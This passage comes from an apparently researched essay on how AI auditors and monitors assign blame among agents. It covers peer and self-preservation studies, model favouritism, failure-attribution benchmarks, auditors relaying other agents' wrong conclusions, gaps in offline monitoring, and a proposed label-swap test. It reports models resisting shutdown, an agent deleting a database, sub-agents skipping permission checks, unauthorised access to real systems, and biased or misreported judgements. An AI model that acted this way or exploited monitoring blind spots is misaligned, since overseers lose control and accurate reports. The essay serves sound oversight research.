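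The scenario itself may produce some of the behaviour. An evaluator that reads about its relationship with a peer, and then learns that the peer's survival depends on its score, is in a situation more like a story about loyalty than a routine review. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* shows how much such details can matter. It gave four models decisions about shutdown, with and without information about a peer. This information affected even decisions about the model's own shutdown, raising the rate of self-preservation from 1% to 43% for GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% for Gemini 3 Flash.

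The four models also responded differently, in ways the study calls strategic override, normative refusal and full compliance. In an audit, an evaluator that openly refuses to take part in a shutdown can still report an accurate score, so a person can decide what to do, but one that works around the decision leaves that person with bad information.

Some evidence also points against a general preference for AI. Cassel and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Xie, Chen and colleagues in which most agents sent less money to AI partners than to human ones in trust games. In the boarding-school experiment, agents favoured their own group against other agents but not against a group they took to be human. In Anthropic's experiment on conflicting orders, agents disabled one another's accounts even though every rival was a copy of the same model.

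### Regard for another model's welfare

The broadest study of how models treat one another appeared in November 2026. Cassel and colleagues use the term *welfare regard* for a tendency to care, for another party's own sake, whether an action will help or hurt it. They leave open whether models have any welfare, and measure only whether a model's behaviour is consistent with such a disposition. They tested Kimi K3, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in seven settings:

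- As a manager, the model sees an automated reviewer insult its subagent, and can comfort the subagent or file a complaint about the reviewer.
- As a coworker, it can give up scarce resources to another agent. This role has three versions, with a shared queue for computing jobs, a shared system for testing code, and a procurement task.
- As a peer, it reads messages from an agent that is struggling with a difficult proof.
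- As a researcher, it designs an experiment that might be bad for the model under study.
- As a monitor, it reviews a conversation in which one agent treats another harshly.

Opus 4.8 showed regard most often, in 38% of cases averaged across the settings, compared with 27% to 32% for the other models. The ranking varied a lot between settings. For example, Grok 4.3 had the second-lowest average but gave up its place in the queue most often.

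Claude and Gemini showed more regard for their own families, while Grok showed less for other Grok models than for any other models. Claude's rate was 48% when the other model was also a Claude and 36% when it came from another developer. This gap appeared in five of the seven settings, although the gap in the monitor setting did not replicate. Gemini's preference came mainly from the manager and peer settings, where Claude's was close to zero. A model can therefore favour its family in one setting but not in another, so results from one setting are weak evidence about the rest.

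Cassel and colleagues also separated the effect of the other model's name from that of its behaviour. In the procurement setting, Opus 4.8 shared resources in 51% of cases with a GPT-5.5 agent labelled Opus 4.8, but in only 15% with an Opus 4.8 agent labelled GPT-5.5. Only the name, not the underlying model, had a reliable effect. Claude apparently responded to the label even though the two models behaved differently enough to notice (GPT-5.5, for example, made fewer requests for resources).

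Some of this preference could be reasonable, since a model may have better grounds for predicting what another copy of itself will do, and so for trusting it with shared resources. But Claude didn't give this as its reason. It usually said that sharing was efficient when the other agent had the Claude name, and that it was keeping the resources to focus on its own task when the agent had another name. It also rated the two models as about equally capable, at roughly 75 out of 100.

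Claude dealt with another Claude in 510 transcripts. It admitted that the other model's identity had influenced it in about 10% of them, and never mentioned that identity in about 71%. The 10% figure somewhat understates how often Claude admitted the influence in the settings where the preference mattered, because most of the transcripts came from the researcher and monitor settings. In the three coworker settings, the rate was 20% to 35%, although these samples were small. Opus 4.8 graded the transcripts, so a Claude model was judging whether Claude had acknowledged its own bias.

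A model's regard for another AI system can also depend on features unrelated to family, such as size. When acting as a researcher, Claude raised more concerns about larger models than smaller ones. When asked to make a false promise to a very small model, Claude wrote that lying to it "isn't a meaningful ethical issue". This is hard to reconcile with a general loyalty to AI systems, and fits better with Claude judging which systems might have interests.

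### From sympathy to leniency

A judge can care about a culprit's welfare without being lenient about the culprit's fault. A manager may find that an employee caused a serious accident through carelessness and still argue against firing them. In Malle and colleagues' path model, blame depends on causation, intention, reasons, obligation and capacity, not on the culprit's wellbeing. Regard for a peer would bias an audit only if it changed how the auditor judged those factors, for example by making the auditor too quick to accept that an agent could not have known better.

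In the manager setting, Claude, Gemini and GPT together comforted the insulted subagent in 43% of cases, but no model filed a complaint about the reviewer in more than 10% of its trials, although the reviewer was plainly in the wrong. So a model that comforts a victim does not necessarily hold anyone responsible. If sympathy and blame are also separate in how models treat culprits, a model that is kind to a failing agent may still write an accurate report about it.

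Concern for other agents could also make an auditor harsher. When one agent destroys another's work, an auditor who sympathises with the victim may look for someone to blame. In Anthropic's experiment on conflicting orders, each agent could be both a culprit and a victim, so an auditor's sympathy would favour whichever agent the account showed being harmed first.

Expressions of distress are a more specific reason for concern. In a version of the peer setting with scripted messages, Claude stayed on its own task when the peer showed little or moderate distress, but was extremely likely to abandon that task for the peer when the peer wrote that it was completely stuck and felt like a failure. Replit's agent wrote "I panicked" in its confession. If a model auditor responds to such language as Claude did, it may be gentler with an agent that describes its distress than with one that reports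 the same deletion in neutral terms, even though the evidence is the same.

Cassel and colleagues say nobody has established a link between welfare regard and collusion in current models. They raise the question in discussing the Hugging Face break-in, which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated. METR concluded that agents had joined the attack from "a general inclination to help their peers". Some had risked their own scores to test techniques for others. But the agents may have regarded the whole group as a single self, in which case they were not being generous to anyone else. Helping a peer reach a goal is also different from excusing that peer afterwards as an auditor, which has a different task and can see the record.

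The best available comparison suggests that a model may favour its own family when sharing resources but not when judging misconduct. Opus 4.8 strongly favoured agents with the Claude name in the procurement setting. But in Anthropic's grading test, where models rate how safe a piece of misconduct was, Mythos 5.1 was the first model since Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias, which implies that Opus 4.8 had shown none.

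The most likely reason is that the two tasks allow different amounts of discretion. No fact in the procurement setting determines how much to share, while a transcript in which an agent misleads its user largely settles whether the agent behaved safely. Another of Cassel and colleagues' results supports this reading. In the setting with a shared system for testing code, Claude almost always shared when the prompt made it responsible for all the agents, and almost never when the prompt made it responsible only for its own service. The gap between a Claude peer and a GPT peer was largest when the prompt gave little detail about Claude's role. If this reading is right, favouritism in blame would be most likely in incidents like the deleted database, where the log supports more than one reasonable ranking of the culprits, and least likely in the clear-cut cases that developers tend to use in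 their tests.

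## What happens when models audit other models?

An impartial auditor can still blame the wrong party if it can't work out what happened. Researchers study this ability as *failure attribution*, the task of identifying the agent and step that caused a multi-agent system to fail. Models seem to have improved at it since 2025, but they still usually pick the wrong step. They do far worse when the record contains another agent's wrong conclusion about where the fault began.

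### Naming the agent and the step

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues released Who&When, the first benchmark for this task, with failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. The right answer in Who&When is the earliest decisive error. An error is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, as Guo, Long and Zhang explain in *BLADE* (2026). Zhang and colleagues' best method named the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%, according to *Audit Without Verification*, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

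Who&When's logs show what each agent wrote but not what it had been told, so an agent that followed a bad instruction can look the same as one that made the mistake itself. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that, because of this gap, developers can't reliably identify the culprit in at least 21% of Who&When's 184 failures. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failures from three systems and also records each agent's instructions, incoming messages and tool use. The table shows how well an auditor that could search the log did with different amounts of information.

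| What the auditor could use | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full trace | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Full trace, and the ability to re-run the system | 66.7% | 33.3% |

In all three rows, the auditor also knew the correct answer to the task that the system had failed. Without that answer, its accuracy on full traces fell to 59.1% for identifying the agent at fault and 26.1% for identifying the step. A model that searched for the fault by repeatedly halving the log found the agent in only 38.9% of cases and the step in 12.9%, even with the full trace and the correct answer.

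The rise from 14.2% to 30.3% is not a reliable measure of progress, because the two benchmarks use different logs and different rules for assigning blame. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent fails to catch it. The first agent is at fault under Who&When's rule, but the checker is at fault under TraceElephant's, because the system could still have recovered until the checker missed the error. An auditor that followed one benchmark's rule perfectly would therefore get this case wrong on the other.

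In the deleted-database case, the culprit would probably be the coding agent under Who&When's rule and the approving agent under TraceElephant's. TraceElephant's rule takes account of obligation, since it depends on whose job it was to catch the mistake, but the approving agent had little capacity to catch this one. An auditor couldn't name the engineer on either benchmark, because the answer must be one of the system's own components. A high score therefore wouldn't show that an auditor divides blame fairly between machines and people.

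Experts disagree about these cases as well. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a third benchmark, for which three experts independently read 289 logs, marked every step they thought had led to the failure, and explained why. They differed in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one expert might expect a system to search the web before writing any code, while another thinks starting with code is fine, so they see different steps as the mistake.

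In and colleagues found that models sampled several times produced a range of answers that matched different experts. They conclude that models scored low on earlier benchmarks because the benchmarks accepted only one answer, not because the models lacked ability. The criticism of the labels is fair, but the conclusion seems too generous to the models, since allowing several guesses and accepting several answers both make a match easier. Models also do badly when researchers plant a single defect, so that its origin isn't open to dispute.

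A common difficulty is telling an agent that introduces an error from one that passes it on. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a program correctly finds that Braintree and Honolulu are the farthest-apart birthplaces of US presidents. The next agent misreads this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ends up in the final answer. In their method, a model checks selected handovers between steps and decides whether the receiving agent introduced, inherited or repaired an error. The model then rereads the whole log with these findings attached.

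On 1,228 failed runs, this method found the right step more often than giving the model the whole log, by 2.2 to 11.1 percentage points depending on the set of logs. A map of which step relied on which had mixed effects by itself, but adding the handover checks raised accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 points on all four sets tested. The distinction matters for blame because an agent that faithfully repeats a false report often had no way of knowing it was false. The approving agent in the database case was in roughly this position when it received a false reason for the deletion.

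Even with full traces, auditors blame the wrong component about a third of the time. Random mistakes would mostly cancel out over many incidents, but systematic ones can look like bias against a particular model. Suppose an auditor tends to blame whichever component acted last, and a company always uses a Claude model to plan and a GPT model to act. The reports will look biased against GPT, and nobody could tell from them alone that the auditor would tend to blame Claude if the company swapped the two models.

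### One clause in a report

A full trace is often unavailable, especially when different companies run different parts of a system. The auditor then has to rely on reports filed by the agents, which can include an *upstream conclusion*, an earlier agent's statement of who was at fault. *Audit Without Verification*, a September 2026 study by Paul-Peter Arslan, tested how such conclusions affect an auditor.

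Six agents handled a simulated supply chain, from raw-material certification through manufacture, inspection, freight and distribution to a shop. In each defective run, Arslan planted one defect at one of the first five links, equally often at each. The defect was either a quantity that contradicted earlier figures or a missing record. Each agent reported whether it had noticed a problem, what kind, where it suspected the problem had started, and why. An auditor then had to name the link where the defect entered.

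All six agents in a chain ran on the same model, either GPT-4.1 mini or Claude Haiku 4.5. The main auditor, Qwen3-30B, came from a different developer. It read the agents' reports in some runs and the raw documentation for the same events in others. Arslan also ran a version that removed only the clause "Suspected origin: step N" from the reports.

| Model in the chain | Did any agent name the true origin? | Auditor's accuracy from full reports | From reports without the clause | From raw documents |
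|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | No | 4.1% | 45.2% | 60.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Yes | 70.5% | 55.7% | 76.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 8.7% | 35.4% | 69.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 80.6% | 71.6% | 69.1% |

The auditor's 4.1% accuracy is much lower than the 20% expected from picking one of the five links at random. Always accusing the same well-chosen link would have been right in 31% of these runs. None of the agents in these runs had named the true origin, so an auditor that only copied them would have scored zero, which is close to the observed 4.1%. Across all runs, 95% of the auditor's choices were origins that an agent had already proposed.

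Missing information can't be the whole explanation, because removing a clause made the auditor more accurate. When the agents were wrong, removing the clause cut the share of verdicts that matched one of their suggestions from 94.4% to 3.4%. The auditor also answered more often without the clause, declining 26.2% of the time rather than 34.8%, so the improvement didn't come from skipping hard cases. Arslan had collected the two sets of answers two days apart, and the model could have changed in between, so Arslan repeated the comparison with both versions shuffled together. The gain for GPT chains was almost the same, at 41.3 points against 41.2.

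The free text in a report could also have helped the auditor, once the clause was removed, by naming the true origin. It almost never named the origin in the GPT chains. In the Claude chains, it did so in 31.5% of the runs where the agents' stated conclusions were wrong, and excluding the runs where it did reduced the gain from 26.7 to 20.1 points. The clause explains only part of the problem, because the auditor still did better with the raw documents than with the shortened reports.

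The last row of the table shows the opposite effect. When at least one Claude agent had named the true origin, the auditor was more accurate with the full reports (80.6%) than with the raw documents (69.1%). An agent that was present when something went wrong may notice things that are hard to recover afterwards. The auditor's mistake was to trust the reports' conclusions about as readily when they were wrong as when they were right.

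Arslan preregistered a different hypothesis, that agents who share responsibility would report fewer problems as the number of companies in the chain grew, and neither model's results supported it. Arslan planned the comparison of reports with documents as a descriptive analysis and added the clause experiment later as an exploratory one. But the effects are too large and consistent to have come from searching through the data, and they appeared again with other auditors and in another setting.

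Models also adopt each other's conclusions in conversation. *Audit Without Verification* cites Hao and colleagues (2026), who studied debates between models and found that in 57% to 77% of cases of strict conformity, a model replaced a right answer with a wrong one. An auditor reading a file has less reason to conform than a debater, since no one is arguing with it.

This result matters for every bias in blame, because an auditor with no bias of its own may still pass on another model's. Suppose the coding agent in the database case reports that the cause was "an ambiguous instruction from the manager". This could be self-serving or an honest mistake. If the auditor treats the statement as Qwen3-30B treated the agents' conclusions, the final report will blame the manager either way. A label swap on the auditor would not reveal the problem, since the auditor would have relayed the same conclusion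 about anyone.

Applying this result to blame is an extrapolation. In the experiment, the auditor had to say where a defect entered, which is a question about cause, and it answered by naming a link in the chain instead of writing an account. An auditor asked who was at fault might be more sceptical of an agent's excuse than of a technical note about a missing certificate.

### When does it pay to remove the conclusion?

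Deleting the clause helps when the agents' conclusion is wrong and can hurt when it is right, so the net effect depends on how often the agents are wrong. If *p* is the share of runs in which they are wrong, the change in accuracy for GPT chains is:

$$\Delta = 41.2\,p - 14.7\,(1 - p)$$

This is zero when *p* = 14.7 / (41.2 + 14.7) = 14.7 / 55.9, or about 26%. Above that value, removing the clause makes the auditor more accurate on average. For Claude chains, the same calculation gives 9.0 / 35.7, or about 25%.

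In 59.5% of the GPT runs, no agent had named the true origin, far above the break-even point. This happened in only about 27% of the Claude runs, so removing the clause barely changed the auditor's overall accuracy on Claude chains, from 63.2% to 63.5%.

The break-even point of 26% is imprecise. The 95% interval for the loss in GPT chains runs from 4.9 to 25.5 points, so if the gain is held fixed, the break-even point could be anywhere from 11% to 38%. The break-even point also changes with the auditor and the task. Arslan tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 as auditors on about 200 runs per condition, then repeated the experiment in software delivery, where six companies' agents took in source code, built, tested and analysed it, scanned it for security flaws, and released it.

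| Setting | Model in the chain | Change when agents were wrong | Change when agents were right | Break-even share of wrong conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain, Qwen3-30B as auditor | GPT-4.1 mini | +41.2 | −14.7 | 26% |
| Supply chain, Qwen3-30B as auditor | Claude Haiku 4.5 | +26.7 | −9.0 | 25% |
| Supply chain, GPT-5 as auditor | GPT-4.1 mini | +23.1 | −30.0 | 56% |
| Supply chain, GPT-5 as auditor | Claude Haiku 4.5 | +8.5 | −4.5 | 35% |
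| Supply chain, Sonnet 5 as auditor | GPT-4.1 mini | +39.0 | −17.5 | 31% |
| Supply chain, Sonnet 5 as auditor | Claude Haiku 4.5 | +30.5 | −1.5 | 5% |
| Software delivery | GPT-4.1 mini | +47.7 | −1.7 | 3% |
| Software delivery | Claude Haiku 4.5 | +61.1 | +4.0 | Always pays |

(The paper lists the costs for GPT-5 and Sonnet 5 without saying which is which. The table assumes that they come in the same order as the gains.)

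The gain is reliable in all eight rows, but the loss is indistinguishable from zero for both newer auditors on Claude chains and for both chains in software delivery. The software records apparently contained enough evidence for the auditor to find the origin, so it lost little when it could no longer read the agents' opinions.

More capable auditors were not consistently more independent. With the clause present and the agents wrong, GPT-5 found the true origin in 5.0% of GPT runs, barely better than the much smaller Qwen3-30B. Sonnet 5 found it in 13.5% of those runs and 46.0% of the Claude ones, the best result for any auditor. Without the clause, GPT-5 scored 28.1% on GPT chains, compared with 45.2% for Qwen3-30B. If the losses in the table belong to the auditors, as assumed, a company using GPT-5 to audit those chains would gain less than two points by removing the clause, even though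 the agents are wrong 59.5% of the time.

The paper's overall and conditional figures are also inconsistent. It reports that removing the clause raises overall accuracy for GPT chains from 26.0% to 35.5%, a gain of 9.5 points. Combining the conditional figures in their stated proportions instead gives a rise from about 31.0% to 49.5%, a gain of about 18.5 points. The two sets of figures must come from different runs or treat missing answers differently. The break-even calculation uses only the conditional figures, so it can still be valid, but the benefit it predicts for a whole system may be about twice what the paper measured.

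### Accusations when nothing was wrong

An auditor should also be able to report that nobody did anything wrong. Arslan gave Qwen3-30B reports from runs with no defect and told it that a defect might or might not exist and that finding none was an acceptable answer. In the 7,996 of these runs where no agent had raised an alarm, the auditor accused nobody.

The auditor did much worse when an agent had raised a false alarm. In those runs, it named an innocent party 34.4% of the time for GPT chains and 62.6% of the time for Claude chains. Claude agents seldom raised false alarms (only 281 runs), but when they did, the auditor asserted that a defect existed 74.7% of the time. It did so in only 40.4% of the Claude runs that contained a defect.

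The paper describes the auditor as a relay that almost never originates an accusation. The auditor accused nobody in 7,996 runs, but this is limited evidence for that description, because accusing nobody was the right answer every time. The result shows that the auditor doesn't invent faults, but not whether it would notice a real defect that all six agents had missed. The figure for defective runs doesn't show this either, because it mixes runs in which agents raised an alarm with runs in which they didn't.

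The wording of the auditor's instructions also had a large effect. An earlier prompt told the auditor that a defect had been introduced. When that was false and every agent had stayed silent, the auditor accepted the claim in 62.3% of GPT runs and 83.3% of Claude runs. Even when the claim was true, it reduced accuracy on GPT runs, which was 26.0% with this prompt and 38.2% with the neutral one. A company that asks a model "which agent caused this?" is therefore telling it that an agent is to blame, which may be wrong if the cause was a hardware fault or a reasonable decision that turned out badly.

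### Position effects that look like loyalty

The supply-chain agents made errors that could easily be mistaken for prejudice. When a record was missing, GPT-4.1 mini named the first link as the origin in 95% of runs, almost regardless of which record it was. For example, when the quality-control sign-off was missing, agents blamed the first link, which certifies raw materials, in 97% of runs, although quality inspection happens two links later. If one company always supplied the first agent, its staff could reasonably conclude that the other agents were biased against their company.

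Position in the chain also explained these agents' apparent loyalty to their own companies, which vanished when Arslan compared agents at matched positions.

Removing the agents' conclusions doesn't remove position effects, and may create new ones. When the agents were wrong and their conclusions were removed, Qwen3-30B found 73.5% of the defects planted at the fifth link, but only 21.9% at the first and 8.8% at the second. Its average accuracy improved a great deal, but mostly because it caught more defects near the end of the chain. The most likely explanation is that late evidence stays more prominent in a long record, though the experiment didn't test this directly. A developer whose models usually handle early planning would benefit from this pattern even if the auditor showed no favouritism.

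### Claude models reviewing Claude models

AI companies already use models to review models on a large scale, and the reviewing model often comes from the same family as the one it reviews. In an April 2026 risk update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic listed automated monitoring and AI-assisted reviews of code changes among its controls. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of the risks from Claude.

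The monitoring is *offline*, which means that a model reads transcripts after the agent has acted. A security writer's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), gives the details. Claude Opus 4.6 reads what agents wrote in every extended-thinking response from common agent programs, but not the prompts they were answering. Opus 4.8 reads prompts and responses together, but only for a sample:

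- 25% of consequential tool calls from common coding agents
- 0.2% of other internal traffic that involves tools
- about 0.02% of everything else.

A second stage filters out false alarms and passes about 50 transcripts a week to human researchers. At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reported that the company had extended the monitoring to most other internal use of agents.

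The monitor with the widest coverage therefore works with the kind of information that gave the worst results in Chen and colleagues' tests, where auditors given only outputs found the right step in 17% of cases. The comparison is loose, since a monitor only has to notice that something looks wrong, and who caused it can be worked out later. But a dangerous command can look reasonable or reckless depending on what the user asked for, and a monitor that can't read the request can't reliably tell which it is.

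The researchers at the end of this process see only what Claude models have passed on. They will notice if a model flags too many transcripts, but they won't see the ones that a lenient model fails to flag. The amount of human review therefore matters less than whether anyone also reads transcripts that the models cleared.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an incident similar to the database deletion. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster of computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start sub-agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Monitoring covered neither the employee's use of AI nor the sub-agents, and people discovered the problem only because the jobs were gone.

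Anthropic believes that the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but acknowledges that it can't confirm this without a record. The belief may well be correct, but it is also the most favourable account of the company's own model that fits the facts, and readers can't tell whether it is well founded or charitable. In terms of the path model, the evidence shows what the agent caused but not what it intended. It is easier to judge whoever left the old instructions in place and whoever allowed unmonitored agents on that cluster, because their part doesn't depend on the missing log.

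Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases with an agentic search of about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access, and staff found the fourth case in that set in August while preparing material for the evaluator METR.

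Anthropic says its AI search missed an incident involving the company's own AI because it never identified the incident's transcripts as relevant. An unbiased search could have made the same mistake. The company then expanded the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

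Finding all four known cases is reassuring, but four is a small sample. A reviewer that missed 30% of serious incidents would still have about a 24% chance of catching all four (0.7⁴). The known cases may also have been easier to catch than unknown ones, since the people who designed the second scan already knew what they looked like.

The main objection to models auditing other models is that reviewers from the same family may share blind spots. Suppose two reviewers each miss a fifth of serious faults. If their misses are independent, only 4% of faults get past both. If they miss the same faults, 20% do, and the second reviewer adds confidence without catching anything new. Models that share training data and methods are likely to be closer to the second case. When Anthropic assessed Opus 4.8 before its release, for example, Opus 4.7 summarised its training transcripts and scored some of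 its tests. Agreement between those two models shows that they judge alike, but both could still be wrong.

Anthropic's test for favouritism doesn't rule out shared blind spots, because it changes only the name on a transcript. A Claude grader could treat Claude and its rivals alike and still miss a kind of misconduct that Claude models tend not to recognise. Such a blind spot would probably persist even when the grader has a fresh context and nothing at stake, unlike self-attribution bias or the misreporting of a peer's score.

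Using an auditor from another developer probably solves less than it seems to. In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan tested auditors from four developers: Qwen3-30B, GPT-5, Sonnet 5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. All four adopted other agents' mistakes, so the problem occurs across model families. Giving the auditor evidence that didn't already contain an answer helped. When the wrong conclusion was removed, Gemini's accuracy rose by 38.3 points on GPT chains and 25.9 on Claude chains.

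A reviewer from the same family may even have an advantage. With the wrong conclusion removed, Sonnet 5 found the true origin in 76.5% of the Claude chains but only 52.5% of the GPT chains, while GPT-5 did slightly better on GPT chains (28.1% against 24.5%). Perhaps each auditor found reports from its own family easier to interpret. The evidence for this advantage is weak because the chains differed in other ways. In the Claude runs where the agents were wrong, more of the defects were at the fifth link, where they are easier to find, and more of the reports mentioned the true origin in their free text. Still, the results suggest that an auditor from the same family could be better at understanding a log, even if it is also worse at questioning it.

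Outside reviewers have a related problem when they depend on the company's account. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR, 2026) is based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, though it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions. The reviewers were people from another organisation, not models related to Claude, but the document they read already contained Anthropic's conclusions. They describe the review as relatively lightweight and expect different terms in future.

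## How can bias in blame be measured?

Anthropic's favouritism test, which changes only the name on a transcript, is a good starting point for measuring bias in blame. But such a label swap measures bias only if nothing else relevant to fault changes with the label, which is hard to arrange. Nobody seems to have run a full label swap on incident reports, but researchers have tried most of the parts on related judgements, such as grading essays or checking recommendations. The deleted database is a convenient case for combining them.

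### A test on the deleted database

1. Write a single log of the incident. It should state what each party knew, could do and was supposed to do, and it has to be believable under every label. Nobody would accept that a person typed forty commands in nine seconds.
2. Write an innocent twin of the log. In the twin, the manager names the database and confirms in writing that it holds only test data, so whoever runs the command has little to answer for. The supply-chain experiments in *Audit Without Verification* paired defective runs with clean ones in the same way.
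3. Change who ran the deletion command. Five labels cover the main questions: "the operator" with no further identity, a human operator, the judge's own model, another model from the judge's family, and another developer's model.
4. Change the judge's role. The prompt can make the judge a reviewer, give it no role, or tell it that it ran the command itself. The version with no role helps to separate excuses by the actor from fault-finding by the reviewer, which the Ambiguous Failure Benchmark could not do.
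5. Ask for a blame score from 0 to 10 for each party and, in a separate conversation, for a written incident report. Separate scores are easier to interpret than shares that must total 100%.
6. Repeat all this with many other incidents, some clear-cut and some ambiguous.

The actor's role can be paired only with the judge's own label, so each log has 11 combinations of label and role (five labels in each of the two other roles, plus the judge's own label in the actor's role). A log and its twin together produce 22 scores and 22 reports per incident, before any repeats.

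The score and the report need to come from separate conversations because asking a model for reasons can change its answer. Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, found that GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 favoured options because of their order and labels, and that asking for a justification changed how strong these biases were.

The labels themselves should differ only in whether they describe a human or an AI. In the first version of *The human-authorship halo* (2025), a study of literary style, one label read "AI-generated, written by GPT-4" and the other named the French author Raymond Queneau, so a judge could have preferred Queneau for his fame. The researchers repeated the experiment with "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and the preference for the human label remained. The database test could likewise use "a human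 operator" and "an AI operator" rather than "a junior contractor" and "Claude", which differ in other ways too.

A model's name also carries a reputation, which "your own model" does not. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided names in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. Ten models rated sets of story ingredients that the prompt described as "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", and half of these labels were false. The average rating was about 4.9 out of 7 with the self-label and 4.5 with the other label, regardless of who had made the selection. The judges had earlier rated unlabelled selections, which made it possible to distinguish favouritism from hostility. Compared with those ratings, the self-label raised scores and the other label lowered them.

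This effect is larger than those Khullar and colleagues and Anthropic found when they stated who had written a patch or transcript, probably because rating story ingredients leaves more to the judge's discretion. The blame test therefore needs ambiguous incidents as well as clear-cut ones.

### Labels that change the question

*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) reports a label swap on opinions. Four models (o3-mini, Deepseek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) wrote 4,800 short statements on 24 topics, such as pandemic lockdowns and Taiwan's sovereignty. Each model rated its agreement with every statement under ten conditions, which produced 192,000 ratings. The prompt either gave no source or attributed the statement to a person of unstated nationality, a person from France, China or the United States, an unnamed language model,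 or one of the four models by name.

Whether the source was a person or a language model made little difference. Compared with no source, the label "LLM" lowered Mistral's agreement by 0.85 percentage points, Deepseek's by 0.53 and Grok's by 0.34, and raised o3-mini's by 0.60. The label "a person" also lowered agreement in the first three models and raised o3-mini's by 0.67. So most of o3-mini's apparent preference for language models was a response to having any source at all, and comparing only an AI label with no label would have been misleading.

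Nationality mattered much more. When the source was "a person from China", Deepseek's agreement fell by 6.18 points overall and by 24.43 points on international relations. Its agreement with one statement in favour of Taiwan's independence was 85% when the source was "a person" and 0% when the source was "a person from China". It explained that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. Germani and Spitale think that models adopt the view they expect the named source to hold. If so, Deepseek's scores partly reflected whether the statement suited the speaker rather than whether Deepseek agreed with it.

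Agreeing with an opinion is very different from assigning blame, but the same thing could easily happen in the database test. The label "an AI operator" may lead a judge to consider what an AI should have known, even if the log records what information this one had.

### The mean shift and the difference in differences

Let $s_J(i, A)$ be the average blame score that judge $J$ gives the operator in incident $i$ under label $A$. Over $n$ incidents, the *mean paired shift* between labels $A$ and $B$ is:

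$$\bar{D}_J = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ s_J(i, A) - s_J(i, B) \right]$$

If $A$ is the judge's own model and $B$ is a rival, a negative shift means the judge blames its own model less than it blames the rival for the same conduct. Pairing compares each incident only with itself, which removes differences between incidents.

Some of the shift may have nothing to do with the judge's identity. If model B has a reputation for carelessness, any judge might blame it a little more. A *reference panel*, meaning judges with no stake in either label, can estimate this effect. The *difference in differences* subtracts the panel's shift from the judge's:

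$$\text{DiD} = \bar{D}_J - \bar{D}_{\text{panel}}$$

All the numbers in this example are invented. The judge runs on model A, and the panel consists of models from other developers.

| Incident (invented scores) | Judge: label A | Judge: label B | Judge's shift | Panel: label A | Panel: label B | Panel's shift | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted database | 5.0 | 6.5 | −1.5 | 6.0 | 6.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
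| Leaked document | 7.0 | 7.5 | −0.5 | 7.0 | 7.5 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| Failed software release | 4.0 | 5.5 | −1.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 | −1.5 |
| Wrong refund | 6.0 | 6.5 | −0.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| Mean | 5.5 | 6.5 | −1.0 | 6.0 | 6.25 | −0.25 | −0.75 |

The judge blames its own model, model A, 1 point less than the rival on average. The panel also blames model A less, by 0.25 points, which leaves 0.75 points of possible favouritism. Four incidents are too few to establish it. The differences between the judge's gap and the panel's have a standard deviation of 0.65, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.8 to +0.3, which includes zero.

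A 90% chance of detecting a true shift of size $\Delta$ requires roughly $10.5\,s^2/\Delta^2$ incidents, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the differences. With the invented spread, detecting a shift of 0.1 points, the size Anthropic reported for Mythos 5.1, would take about 440 incidents.

If every language model favours AI systems over people, a panel of language models will show the same shift as the judge, and subtracting the panel's shift from the judge's will hide the bias. Tests that swap a human and an AI therefore need a human panel. But how people blame humans and machines varies a lot between situations, so this comparison shows only whether a model departs from people, not whether it is fair. A panel also needs labels that name the model, because "your own model" refers to a different model for each panel member.

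Sometimes researchers can't do a true label swap, for example when they only have real logs from different models. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato et al., 2025) uses a regression instead. It predicts a judge's rating from the judge's general leniency, an independent human rating of the same text, and a bonus for the judge's own work. In the paper's illustration, a judge rates its own text 0.65 and another text of equal quality 0.40, so the bonus is 0.25. The method is only as reliable as the human ratings, which for blame would have to come from people who had read the whole log.

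### Averages that cancel out

A judge can be unfair even if its mean shift is near zero. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon to grade the writing in four documents from 0 to 10. Popov wrote all four and changed only the filename, for example from "Document_from_Claude" to "Document_from_Gemini".

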